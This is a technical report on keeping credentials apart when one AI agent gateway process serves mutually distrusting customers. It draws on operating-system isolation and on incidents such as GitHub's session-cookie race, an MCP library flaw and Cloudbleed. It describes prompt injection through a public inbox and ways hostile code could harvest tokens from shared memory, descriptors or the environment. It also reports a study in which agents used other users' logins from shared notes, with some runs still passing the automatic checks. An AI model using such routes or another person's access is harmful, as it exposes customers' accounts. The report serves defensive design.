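# Keeping credentials apart when one AI agent process serves people who do not trust each other

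## Processes, principals and credentials

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or query a database. To act for someone, the agent needs that person's access, usually through a password or token. Developers often run one such program for several people at once and tell them apart by a value in the program's data, such as a session ID. Credential separation is the problem of ensuring that access one person has entrusted to the agent can never be used for another. Operating system designers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when strangers began to share one computer, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

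### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The agent program waits for an event, such as a chat message, a call from another website or a timer. It then sends the model the new message, the conversation so far, any stored notes about the user and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer with no tool request or the program reaches its limit on steps.

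Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent told to fix failing software tests. The model first outputs a request to run the tests, and three fail. It then requests to read two files, and after that to edit one of them and rerun the tests. In the fourth turn, it reports that the tests pass.

The model produces only text. A long-running process called the gateway receives messages, calls the model, opens connections and runs the tools, so each tool call has whatever access the gateway has. Pirch and colleagues list what the gateway needs to act for a user in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. The list includes keys for the model service, the user's account credentials for other services, and local files.

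### One gateway, two customers and a public inbox

Suppose a small company operates a gateway for two customers, Alice and Bob, who run competing businesses. Each customer has given the gateway one token for a mail account and another for a source code repository. The operator has added an API key, a secret string that the model provider uses to identify and bill the operator. The gateway also reads a public inbox for enquiries. Anyone can write to this inbox, and the gateway needs no additional credential to read it. A single process running under one user ID does all of this and holds all five credentials.

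| Credential | Whose access it carries | Whose requests should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's mail token | Alice's | Alice's only |
| Alice's repository token | Alice's | Alice's only |
| Bob's mail token | Bob's | Bob's only |
| Bob's repository token | Bob's | Bob's only |
| Model API key | The operator's | Everyone's, including work on the public inbox |

Alice asks whether the printer has replied about an invoice. The gateway identifies the chat account the message came from and attaches the value `alice` to the request. It sends the text to the model provider with the operator's API key, and the model requests a mail search for the word "invoice". The gateway looks up the mail token stored under `alice`, searches the mailbox with it, passes the result to the model and sends Alice the answer. A second later Bob asks something similar, and his request goes through the same code, with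 `bob` in place of `alice`.

### Principals, labels and credentials

In this report, a principal is any person, organisation or program on whose behalf the agent acts or whose input it takes. Alice, Bob, the operator and the strangers who write to the inbox are all principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations. The definition here is wider because an agent's model also receives text from people who have no authorization.

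The values `alice` and `bob` are labels. A label is a value in the program's own data that records who a piece of data or a request belongs to. Labels are usually tenant IDs or session keys. Programs need them. For example, OpenClaw's gateway queues runs by session key so that two runs in one conversation do not collide, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*.

A credential is anything whose possession gives access. Many tokens fit this definition exactly. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, specify the bearer token, which any party that has it can use without proving anything further, so a copy of Alice's mail token in Bob's hands is as good as the original. Passwords, API keys and private keys are credentials too. So is a connection on which someone has already logged in, even though it may contain no secret to copy: whoever can write to the connection acts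 as the person who opened it. (Linux documentation uses the word differently. In the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* it means the identifying numbers of a process, among them its user ID.)

Alice and Bob are mutually distrusting, which means that each needs protection even if the other is hostile. They need it even when the operator trusts them both. The operator may have checked their identities, signed contracts with them and been right to let both use the service, but that only means Bob may send requests to the gateway. It doesn't entitle him to read Alice's mail, and Alice never agreed to rely on the operator's opinion of Bob. She needs protection even if Bob is honest, because a thief with his password can send messages as him.

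Two colleagues who share a project mailbox are in a different position, because each already accepts what the other might do with the access. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one gateway for a single operator or a mutually trusting team, and calls for separate gateways for users who may be hostile to each other. Whether or not Alice and Bob are separated, both still rely on the operator, who controls the machine and can read whatever the gateway holds.

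### What the kernel keeps apart

**Process.** A process is a running program with its own memory, its own table of open files and a user ID. The *Process overview* in *xv6* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2025), which teaches operating systems through a small Unix-like example, calls the process the unit of isolation. It prevents one program from spying on or wrecking another program's memory and file descriptors, but it doesn't stop one part of a program from reading another part's data within the same process.

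**Address space.** A process's address space is the range of memory addresses it can use, and it holds the program's instructions and all its working data. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020) gives the example of a process that reads its address 0 while the hardware fetches the data from 320 KB into physical memory. Address 0 in another process leads to a different location. A program therefore cannot reach another process's data by guessing an address, because none of its own addresses leads there unless the kernel has arranged for the two processes to share memory.

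**Kernel.** The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Programs send it requests, which it checks and then carries out or refuses. The processor stops programs from bypassing the kernel. Cox and colleagues explain in *User mode, supervisor mode, and system calls* that ordinary programs run in user mode, in which the processor will not execute certain instructions, including the one that changes which memory the program can reach. To open a file, a program makes a system call, which switches the processor into supervisor mode at an entry point chosen by the kernel, so that the program cannot skip the checks by jumping to the code after them.

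A **file descriptor** is a small number by which a process refers to an open file, a network connection or a pipe to another process. The Linux manual's *open(2)* describes it as an index into the process's table of open files, so the same number can refer to something else in another process. When a process opens a file, it requests read access, write access or both. The descriptor keeps that access, and the kernel does not check who is asking each time the process uses it. The descriptor also keeps referring to the same file if someone later deletes the file's name or points it at another file. A process can create a file with read-only permissions and still write to it through the descriptor it got at creation, because the permissions apply only to later attempts to open the file.

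A **user ID** is the number the kernel uses to decide which files and processes a process may access. According to the Linux manual, child processes inherit copies of their parent's user ID, so a tool that the gateway starts for Bob normally has the same user ID as one it starts for Alice. The kernel has no record of either customer. It records one gateway process with one user ID, and `alice` and `bob` are just data in that process's memory.

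### Who checks a label and who checks a boundary

The gateway checks its own labels, whereas the kernel and the memory hardware check the boundary between processes. If labels are the only separation, the program that needs constraining is also the program that applies the constraint.

The gateway might fetch a mail token with `tokens[label]["mail"]`. If a mistake elsewhere leaves `bob` in `label` while the gateway is handling a request from Alice, the lookup returns Bob's token. The mail service accepts it because it is genuine, and Alice gets Bob's mail. If Alice had her own process that had never loaded Bob's tokens, the same mistake would produce an error because that process would have no entry for `bob`. Hostile code running there could not find Bob's tokens by searching the process's memory either.

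Saltzer and Schroeder described the simplest hardware for this. A special register in the processor holds the lowest memory address that the current program may use and how far past it the program may go. Circuitry compares every memory reference with these two values. Only the supervisor, the ancestor of today's kernel, can load the register, and an extra bit in the processor records whether the supervisor is running. Modern machines use tables of memory pages instead of one register, but the check still takes place outside the program on every access, even if the program has a bug.

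OpenClaw's documentation describes a session key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token". The key determines which conversation a message belongs to, but does not establish what the sender is allowed to do. Pirch and colleagues found that in many agents of this kind, the model, tools, stored memory and file access share one application-level trust domain, with no lower layer that always enforces the rules.

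Process boundaries can also fail. Kernels contain bugs, and Cox and colleagues warn that a malicious program may trick the kernel or the hardware into breaking the isolation. Still, an attacker has to find such a flaw, or a channel that somebody left open, to cross from one process to another, whereas a single wrong value in the gateway can be enough to cross from one label to another.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

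A process that holds access for several principals can misuse that access even when nobody breaks into it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, was stored in a directory named SYSX. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics there in a file called STAT. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, BILL, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

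According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler acted on authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to write the statistics under its own licence and the debugging output under the user's rights, but it could not tell the operating system which authority applied to each write. A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into using authority it holds for another.

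The obvious fixes were inadequate. Blocking the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory would have stopped people from sending output elsewhere, which they had good reasons to do. Blocking writes to SYSX would have affected users with legitimate access there. A list of forbidden files would have needed a new entry for every new sensitive file. Tymshare's engineers eventually added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. This would have protected the billing file, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities, some of them unrelated to files.

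Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for writing to it, and so could not pass one to the compiler. File descriptors are partly similar, since each identifies one open file and grants access to it.

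The gateway's labels resemble Tymshare's added system call. As long as the code selects Bob's repository token for Bob's request, the repository service will reject it for Alice's repository. But the gateway can also access Alice's token, so it has to select the correct one every time, and the requests come from a model that a stranger's email can influence, an attack known as prompt injection.

Least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, limits the damage a wrong choice can do. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The compiler needed to write one file but had permission to write a whole directory. The gateway holds five credentials but needs only two, Alice's mail token and the model API key, to answer her question about the invoice. It needs only the API key to summarise a stranger's enquiry,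 but the other four credentials are in the same memory while it does so.

Saltzer and Schroeder also support the principle because it shortens investigations. If someone misuses Alice's repository token, investigators have to check every program that could have used it. In the shared gateway, that includes all the code that runs for Bob and for the public inbox. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design violates one, it should be reviewed carefully to make sure that any resulting trouble is either accounted for or unimportant.

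## What everyone served by one process shares

The kernel does not keep Alice and Bob apart inside the gateway. How much either could reach of what belongs to the other therefore depends on the process's memory, open connections, environment and user ID, and on what it passes to the programs it starts.

A gateway that handles several requests at once usually uses either threads or an event loop. Threads are sequences of instructions that the kernel schedules independently inside one process. In an event loop, a single thread switches to another request while the first waits for the network. Threads are the more favourable case because the kernel can at least distinguish between them, whereas an event loop handles Alice's and Bob's requests on the same thread at different moments.

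### Memory

Linux creates threads and processes with the same system call, and flags determine what the new thread or process shares with its creator. According to the Linux man-pages' *clone(2)* (2025), the flag `CLONE_VM` makes both run in the same memory space, where each can see what the other writes. Without the flag, the new process gets a separate copy of the memory, and later writes by one do not affect the other. The flag that places a new thread in its creator's process requires a second flag, which requires `CLONE_VM`, and the kernel rejects any call that sets one of these flags without the one it requires. Linux therefore cannot create a thread with private memory.

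The Linux man-pages' *pthreads(7)* explains that under POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, threads share global memory but each has its own stack. Functions keep their local variables on the stack. The stacks are separate only so that threads do not overwrite each other's work. They all lie in the same address space, so code in one thread can read a token in another thread's local variable if it has the address.

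Suppose the gateway keeps Alice's mail token in a variable called `alice_mail_token`. Despite the variable's name, nothing in memory marks the token's bytes as hers, and the processor lets any code in the process read them. Correct code for Bob's requests will never do so, but the process may also contain a plug-in with a malicious update, a library with a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code, or a tool that executes Python written by the model. Any of these could search memory for strings that look like tokens. Python code could skip the search by importing the gateway's module and reading the token table by name.

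*Quine* (Ke, 2026) observes that many agent frameworks manage agents as objects inside one application process and imitate fault isolation with exception handlers. An exception handler keeps the gateway running when Bob's task fails, but it does not limit what Bob's task can read. In Ke's system, each agent is a separate process with its own memory.

### File descriptors

All the threads in a process normally share one table of open files. A descriptor that one thread opens works in all of them until any thread closes it. Suppose the gateway has logged in to Alice's mail server and the connection is descriptor 12. Code running for Bob can find that descriptor by trying small numbers in turn, then write to it and act as Alice without her token.

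Encryption adds a step to this attack but doesn't prevent it. The mail server would reject plain commands written to descriptor 12, because data must be encrypted with keys that both ends agreed on when the connection opened. But the gateway's copy of those keys is in its memory, inside the mail client object, which Bob's code can call like any other object. A connection to a database on the same machine is often unencrypted, in which case the descriptor alone is enough.

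Sharing one descriptor table also makes accidents possible. If a thread closes descriptor 12 while another thread still has the number stored, the kernel may assign 12 to the next connection anyone opens. The other thread's next write to 12 then goes to that connection.

### Environment and working directory

The environment is a list of `NAME=value` strings that a program receives when it starts. Operators often pass secrets this way, so the gateway's model API key may well be there. A process has only one environment. Some libraries read their token from a variable with a fixed name, so developers are tempted to set `MAIL_TOKEN` to Alice's token, call the library, and then set it to Bob's for the next request. If the two requests overlap, the library may read Bob's token while working for Alice.

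Overlapping use of the environment can also crash the process. POSIX requires most library functions to work correctly when several threads call them at once, but the Linux man-pages list the functions that read and change the environment among the exceptions. EdgeDB's *C stdlib isn't threadsafe and even safe Rust didn't save us* (2025) describes such a crash, which happened while the database company was moving its networking code from Python to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The process died during tests on one type of processor, but the tests appeared to hang for hours and the engineers suspected a deadlock.

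After an input or output error in one thread, Python was looking up the environment variable `LANGUAGE` to choose the language of the error message. At the same time, another thread was setting two environment variables for the location of the machine's security certificates. The list of environment variables had no room for them, so the C library, the standard code through which most programs call the kernel, moved the list about 60 megabytes away in memory. The first thread kept reading at the old address. The memory allocator had already overwritten the marker at the end of the old list with a number, and the thread crashed when it treated that number as an address.

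Rust has a lock that prevents Rust code from reading and changing the environment at the same time, but the Python side called the C library directly and never took the lock. EdgeDB switched to another encryption library. In the gateway, a library loaded for one of Bob's tools could crash Alice's request in the same way, by setting a variable that neither customer knows about. The GNU C library, the usual one on Linux, has since made reading safer by leaving the old list of variables in memory when it moves the list. That prevents this crash, but all threads still read the same variables.

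Threads in a process also share one current directory, from which the kernel resolves relative paths such as `config/token.json`. If a tool changes into Bob's repository just before Alice's tool opens that path, Alice's tool opens Bob's file. In a discussion among C library developers about giving each thread its own directory, Felker (2022), in *Per-thread file system attributes*, asked whether existing functions that take the starting directory as an argument already solved the problem. Code that uses these functions can avoid depending on the current directory, but any other code in the process can still call them with Bob's directory.

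All threads in a process also share the umask, a setting that removes permissions from newly created files. If one tool loosens it for a moment, another thread may create a token file that every user on the machine can read.

### User ID

In most programs, all threads in a process also share a user ID. The kernel keeps one for each thread, so Alice's requests and Bob's could in principle have different rights inside one process, but POSIX requires the IDs to match and the C library enforces that rule. According to the Linux man-pages' *nptl(7)*, when a thread calls `setuid` or one of eight related functions, the library stores the new ID in a buffer that all threads can read and sends a signal to each of the others, which then makes the same system call. If the gateway switches to a user ID for Alice to open her files, the thread working for Bob switches to it as well.

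Samba, which provides files to Windows machines, has to open each file with the rights of the person who asked for it. Allison (2012), in *Using thread-specific credentials on Linux in Samba with glibc*, explained that Samba could bypass the library and make the system call directly, which changes only the calling thread's ID. Samba then did not need to start a new process for each set of rights, and certain operations ran five to ten times faster. Samba eventually adopted the direct calls. Allison also pointed out that the library does not change all threads at the same instant, so for a short time some threads have the new ID and others the old one.

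Linux also has a filesystem user ID, which governs access to files. C libraries leave it separate for each thread. The Linux manual page *setfsuid(2)* cites the Linux NFS server, another file server, as a program that used it. Felker considers it far more suitable for this purpose than an ordinary user ID, because it exists only to help implement file servers, whereas ordinary user IDs are meant to be security boundaries.

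Per-thread user IDs work in a file server because the server runs its own code for every user. The kernel uses the ID to decide whether a user may open a file, and the design relies on the server to behave properly in every other way. Hostile code running in a thread with Bob's user ID could still read Alice's token, because memory access within a process does not depend on the user ID. It could also use any descriptor the process already had open.

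A thread that serves Alice and then Bob needs some way to switch user IDs, usually a saved ID with greater rights. The Linux manual describes how a program can switch its effective ID, the one the kernel checks, between its real and saved IDs. Hostile code in that thread can make the same call, so it might be able to change the ID back too.

A thread that has permanently given up its rights can still exploit another thread's. The blog EWONTFIX, by a developer of the C library musl, describes a program that starts as root, the user ID with almost unlimited rights, then switches to an ordinary ID and runs code supplied by a user. One thread that is about to exit still has root's ID because the C library did not change it. The hostile code covers the whole address space with new memory containing its own instructions. When the kernel next runs the exiting thread, the thread executes those instructions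 as root.

The musl developer's remedy was to ask the kernel for a complete list of threads and wait until each one had changed its ID or exited. This works only if all the threads are meant to have the same ID. If the gateway deliberately gave Alice's thread one ID and Bob's another, hostile code could always hijack a thread that had someone else's rights. Giving each thread a private descriptor table, which Linux also allows, fails for the same reason.

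User IDs are of limited use for Alice's tokens anyway, because the mail and repository services look only at the token.

### What child processes inherit

Agents often start other programs, especially shells, because running commands is an easy way to let a model test code or edit files. On Unix-like systems, the gateway first creates a copy of itself with `fork`, and the copy then calls `execve` to replace its program with the new one. Bob's shell can access anything from the gateway that remains available after both calls.

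A shell started by the gateway does not keep the gateway's memory. The forked copy starts with everything the gateway had in memory, including all the tokens, but the Linux man-pages' *execve* explains that the call overwrites the old program's data. A token that was only in a program variable is therefore not in the shell's memory. However, some programs fork without calling *execve*. A Python program can create a worker process this way, and that worker keeps a copy of every token loaded before the fork.

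Descriptors stay open across exec unless the program has marked them close-on-exec. Bob's shell may therefore start with the connection to Alice's mail server as its own descriptor 12. If the connection is encrypted, the shell can disrupt it but cannot send commands on it, because the keys disappeared with the gateway's memory. The shell could immediately use an open file of tokens or an unencrypted database connection. Python has marked new descriptors close-on-exec by default since version 3.4, but a library written in another language may not.

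Inheritance can also be deliberate. In Ke's system, every shell receives descriptors 3, 4 and 5, which lead to the agent's own input, output and error streams. This lets a command send a finished result to one channel while its ordinary output goes back to the model. By contrast, a gateway that never marks its descriptors as non-inheritable passes on every connection it has open when it starts a shell.

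The environment is the easiest of these to exploit. The Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* says that a forked child gets a copy of its parent's environment, and *exec(3p)* says that the variants of `exec` that take no environment argument pass the caller's environment to the new program. The child's changes do not affect the parent, but the child can still read any secret it inherits. If the model API key is in the gateway's environment, Bob can ask the agent to run `env`, which prints every variable. The gateway sends the output to the model, and the key can end up in Bob's chat window and in the stored conversation.

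The shell also runs under the gateway's user ID, so it can read any file the gateway can, including a configuration file with both customers' tokens. Depending on the system's settings, the shared ID may let the shell inspect the gateway's memory too.

### Copies in clients, logs, crash dumps and swap

Tokens rarely stay only where the gateway first put them. When the gateway creates a mail client object, the object gets a copy of the token. An HTTP library puts the token in a header for each request, and the header's bytes may stay in memory long after the request has finished. Connection pools keep logged-in connections open for reuse, and those connections no longer need the token.

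If Alice closes her account and the gateway deletes her entry from its table, these copies of her token remain, and Python and JavaScript have no reliable way to overwrite a string. Cancelling the token at the mail service makes the copies useless, although a connection that is already logged in may keep working until it closes.

Secrets also get into log files. A debugging option that records complete HTTP requests will record the tokens in their headers. Error messages often include the web address of the failed request, which can contain a token because some services accept tokens there. One log file usually covers all customers, and it remains after the process has ended.

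A crash dump is a file containing a process's memory at the moment it failed. EdgeDB's engineers opened one from their own program in a debugger and read the environment variables. The program had crashed inside a container, which gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine, but the system had saved the dump outside it, in a directory on the host. A dump from the gateway could contain all five credentials and some of both customers' mail, and an engineer might attach it to a bug report without realising they were in it.

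Swap is disk space where the kernel puts parts of memory when physical memory runs short, so a token may be written to disk even if no program saved it. A process can lock memory to prevent this. According to the Linux man-pages, `execve` removes these locks, so the gateway has to set them itself rather than rely on the program that launched it.

### The inventory for Alice and Bob

The table applies this to the gateway. The last column assumes that the gateway starts Bob's shell in the ordinary way, without extra precautions.

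| Resource | What the gateway has there | Separation between Alice's and Bob's requests | What Bob's shell gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Four customer tokens, the model API key, recent messages | None | Nothing, once `execve` has run |
| Client objects and connection pools | Copies of tokens, encryption keys | None | Nothing, once `execve` has run |
| File descriptors | Logged-in connections, open files | None; one table | Every descriptor not marked close-on-exec |
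| Environment | The model API key, if the operator passes it this way | None; one list | A copy |
| Working directory and umask | One of each | None | The same settings at the start |
| User ID | The gateway's | None; the C library keeps it the same in all threads | The same user ID |
| Configuration files and logs | Tokens and recorded requests | None; the gateway can open them all | Whatever the gateway's user ID may read |
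| Crash dumps and swap | Any part of the gateway's memory | None; both customers' data may be there | Depends on the permissions of the dump file; normally no access to swap |

Each thread has a few things of its own, including its stack, thread ID, last error number and scheduling priority. None of these can prevent code in another thread from reading Alice's token.

The strangers who write to the public inbox own none of the credentials in the table. But if a flaw in the code that reads their messages lets a sender run instructions, that sender can reach every shared resource in the third column, just as hostile code working for Bob could.

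### Counting what hostile code can reach

Suppose a gateway holds *k* credentials from each of *n* customers, plus *s* credentials that everyone's requests use. Hostile code running in that process can reach all *nk* + *s* credentials. For Alice and Bob, *n* = 2, *k* = 2 and *s* = 1, which gives the five credentials in the gateway. If each customer instead had a worker, a process that serves only that customer and holds only that customer's credentials, hostile code in one worker could reach only *k* credentials, which is two in this example.

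The gap widens as the number of customers grows. If 20 customers have four credentials each and share three more, code in the common process can reach 20 × 4 + 3 = 83 credentials, 76 of which belong to other customers, while code in a worker can reach four. A twenty-first customer would put four more credentials within reach of hostile code in the common process, but none within reach of hostile code in an existing worker.

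The figure of four holds only if the workers don't have the shared credentials. A worker that loads all three can reach *k* + *s* = 7 credentials, and a customer who took control of it could run up charges on the operator's model account. To avoid this, the operator can put the shared credentials in a credential broker, a separate process that uses them on request without handing them over.

The formula gives the same weight to a token that can read a calendar and a token that can delete a repository, and it leaves out the mail already in memory. It also assumes that the workers are separate in the other respects listed in the table. If the operator starts 20 workers with the same environment, containing all 83 credentials, hostile code in any worker can reach all 83.

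## How labels inside a process fail

Hostile code inside the gateway could take every credential there, but one customer's data or access can also reach another customer without any hostile code. The gateway may mix up its labels even when everyone involved is honest. A bug may send part of the gateway's memory to an outsider. Someone who can only send messages may get the model to use access that the gateway holds for another customer.

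### GitHub's misplaced session cookies

On 2 March 2021, a GitHub user working in their own account was suddenly logged in as somebody else. They logged out and reported it, and a few hours later a second user reported nearly the same thing. According to GitHub's *How we found and fixed a rare race condition* (2021), both users had received another person's session cookie. A session cookie is a secret string that works like a bearer token. The website gives it to the browser at login, and the browser sends it back with every later request.

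The logs showed that each user had received the right page with the cookie of another user, whose request the same process had handled shortly before. In one case the two requests were consecutive, and in the other two others came between them. GitHub ran its application as several processes, but each process served whichever user's request came next, so the boundaries between processes did not separate users.

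To make pages faster, GitHub had recently moved the code that checks which features a user has enabled into a background thread. Parts of the application were not safe to run in several threads. The engineers knew that an error in a background thread could produce a report with details of an unrelated request. They considered this harmless because Rails, their web framework, creates a new controller object for every request, so they thought each request had its own data. But Unicorn, the web server that passes requests to Rails, kept request data, including cookies, in a single table that it emptied after each request and reused for the next.

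With Alice and Bob in place of GitHub's users, the fault went as follows:

1. Someone who is not logged in requests a page. The request registers a callback, a piece of code for the error reporter to run later. The callback refers to this request's controller and, through it, to Unicorn's table.
2. An error occurs in the background thread, and the error reporter copies the callback.
3. Alice, who is logged in, requests a page. Unicorn puts her cookie in the table.
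4. The error reporter runs the callback to find out whose session the error belongs to. The anonymous request never looked up a session, so its old controller does so now, and finds Alice's cookie in the table.
5. Alice's request ends. Bob requests a page, and the application confirms that he is Bob.
6. The old controller finishes its login check in the background thread and writes Alice's session cookie into the table, which now belongs to Bob's request.
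7. Bob's browser receives Bob's page with Alice's cookie. From then on he is logged in as Alice.

The engineers could reproduce the fault only when the first request was anonymous. A logged-in user's request would already have looked up its session, so the callback would not have searched for a cookie again.

The old controller looked for the current request's cookie, but by then the current request was Alice's. An agent gateway that keeps the current customer in one shared object can fail the same way. There is also more time for this to happen, because a tool call may run for minutes while other customers' requests start and finish.

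In its first notice about the fault, GitHub (2021) estimated that it had affected fewer than 0.001% of sessions, over less than two weeks in total between 8 February and 5 March. Nobody could have triggered it on purpose or aimed it at a particular user. GitHub removed the background thread on 5 March and changed Unicorn on 8 March so that requests no longer shared a table. Despite the low estimate, it then logged out all its users, because it could not rule out from its logs that somebody had received a wrong cookie and not yet used it.

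### Two requests numbered 0

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a client in the agent to send requests to a tool server and receive answers. The protocol's official TypeScript library had a fault that could send one client's answers to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry published on 4 February 2026, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10.

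Suppose the gateway has one MCP client for Alice and another for Bob, and both connect to the same mail server tool. The tool's developer uses a single transport, the object that receives requests and returns answers, for both clients. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536*, the transport maps each request's number to the connection that should carry the answer. By default, every client numbers its requests from 0.

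| Step | Event | Connection stored under 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's client sends request 0, a search of her mail | Alice's |
| 2 | While that search is running, Bob's client sends request 0, a search of his mail | Bob's, which overwrites Alice's |
| 3 | Alice's search finishes, and the transport looks up where to send answer 0 | Bob's |
| 4 | The transport sends Alice's mail to Bob's client | Bob's |

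Bob's client is waiting for an answer numbered 0, so it accepts this one, and the gateway gives Alice's mail to the model as the result of Bob's search. The tool used the right token for each search, but Alice's answer went to Bob's client, so selecting credentials correctly is not enough to keep the two customers apart. The request number was enough to label each request while only one client used the transport, but with two clients, the map needed to record the client too.

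The same advisory covers a second fault, which occurs when a developer creates a new transport for each client but connects them all to one server object. That object stores its transport in a single variable, which every new connection overwrites. If Bob connects while a tool is working for Alice, the final answer still reaches her because the library saved her transport when her request arrived. But any progress messages or questions for the user that the tool sends after Bob connects go to his transport. They reach Bob if he has a request in progress with the same number as Alice's; otherwise the library raises an error. Notices that don't belong to any request always go to the client that connected last.

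Both faults were most common in servers that keep no record of sessions, where reusing one object for everyone seems like a harmless way to save resources. Servers that created a new server object and transport for each session were safe. The fault also spread to software built on the library. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), the mcp-handler package accepted the faulty versions, and its clients could then share state, including authentication context and tool results.

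Unlike GitHub's fault, this one could be exploited deliberately, because clients choose their own request numbers and a hostile client could try to match someone else's. Testers can easily trigger it for the same reason. Version 1.26.0 of the library blocks reuse of these objects by raising an error, so developers find the mistake before their users do.

ChatGPT had a similar fault on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that cancelled requests left unread answers on shared database connections, so later requests could receive another user's data. The bug may have exposed the names, addresses and last four digits of card numbers of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window.

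### Labels that only the model reads

A conventional program compares a label with another value and acts on the result. An agent may also put labels into the text it sends to the model, where their effect depends on how the model interprets them.

Sometimes there is no label. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that direct messages from different people may all go into one main session unless the operator sets up stronger separation. In its example, the members of a laboratory share an agent. One student tells the agent that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. When another student later asks who is free on Friday, the first student's private information may shape the answer.

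Credentials can end up in shared notes in the same way. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users who have accounts in shops, mail and payment services. They put all 763 logins from the users' past sessions into one memory and had the agent retrieve the five notes that best matched each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the retrieved notes included another user's login. They tried 54 ways of storing and retrieving the notes, and only dividing the memory by user kept other users' logins out entirely.

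Agents seldom acted on what they retrieved. DeepSeek's model used another user's access in none of the 60 runs where the notes described past sessions. It did so in three of the 60 runs where the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 such runs.

So and colleagues then built a harder test. They replaced the requester's login for one app with another user's working login and presented it as the requester's own record from earlier sessions. All seven models they tested now used the wrong login, in 28 to 33 of 35 tasks. Depending on the model, the other user's account had changed by the end of four to 15 of the 35 tasks. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine of AppWorld's automatic tests for the task. Across three of the models, 29 runs passed the official check while using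 somebody else's access, so an operator who measures only task success would count them as good results.

Naming the login's owner in the sentence, with the notes otherwise unchanged, reduced misuse of the login from 92 of 305 runs to one of 305 across all seven models. The name's position and grammar seem to matter, since a tag at the end of the line was much less reliable. The tag reduced misuse from 28 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5.

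When the notes wrongly named the requester as the owner, most of the misuse came back. With the owner's name at the start of each line, DeepSeek's model used the other user's login in 32 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 30 of 35, about as often as with no name. The researchers conclude that "Owner text is not access control." A model that follows a label still depends on the program that wrote the label, and that program can make the same kind of mistake as GitHub's.

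The harder test does not show how often this happens in practice, because it uses one simulated environment and an arrangement that So and colleagues chose because it was risky. When they put the requester's own login back alongside the other user's, misuse fell to one of 35 runs for DeepSeek's model and none for Claude Sonnet 5. In the Alice and Bob example, the danger would come when Bob's repository token has expired and been deleted, leaving Alice's as the only repository login in the shared notes.

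### Memory sent to outsiders

The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let outsiders read a server's memory without running any code on it. The bug was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encrypted connections. To check that the other side of a connection is still there, one side can send a message that states the length of its content, and the other side sends the content back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send a few bytes, state a much greater length and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the server's memory.

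This could include passwords and the server's private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the website. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. The internet company Cloudflare initially doubted that attackers could get private keys this way, and set up a test server as a public challenge. Cloudflare reported that two people extracted the server's key about nine hours later, one of them after some 100,000 requests.

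Three years later, Cloudflare also had a leak. The company's servers stand between websites and their visitors, and modify some pages on the way, for example to hide email addresses from programs that collect them. The code that did this moved through a page one character at a time and stopped only if its position was exactly equal to the end of the page. If a page finished with a broken tag, the code could skip past that position. It then kept reading the memory beyond the end and included what it found in the page.

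One Cloudflare process handled traffic for many unrelated websites, so a visitor to one site could receive data from another. Cloudflare (2017) found that the leaked memory contained customers' cookies, passwords, API keys and OAuth tokens. The leak was worst between 13 and 18 February 2017, when about one request in 3.3 million may have leaked memory. Search engines had stored some of the affected pages, and Cloudflare and the search companies found and removed 770 of them, from 161 domains, before Cloudflare announced the leak.

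The private keys for customers' encrypted connections did not leak, because Cloudflare handled those connections in a separate process whose memory the faulty code could not read. The private key that Cloudflare's machines used to encrypt traffic among themselves did leak. It was in the memory of the process with the bug, as were a few other internal secrets. Cloudflare could tell which secrets were safe from which process each one was in, without checking the bug's path through memory.

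Sullivan and Broglie write in *Going Keyless Everywhere* that Heartbleed exposed private keys because the web servers with the bug also kept the keys in memory. In the 2017 incident, Cloudflare kept the keys in a separate process, so it did not have to replace all its customers' certificates, the documents that link a website's name to its key. Sullivan and Broglie also note that this separation would not protect the keys from a bug in the process that held them, and that researchers have since found attacks, such as NetSpectre, that can read memory across process boundaries.

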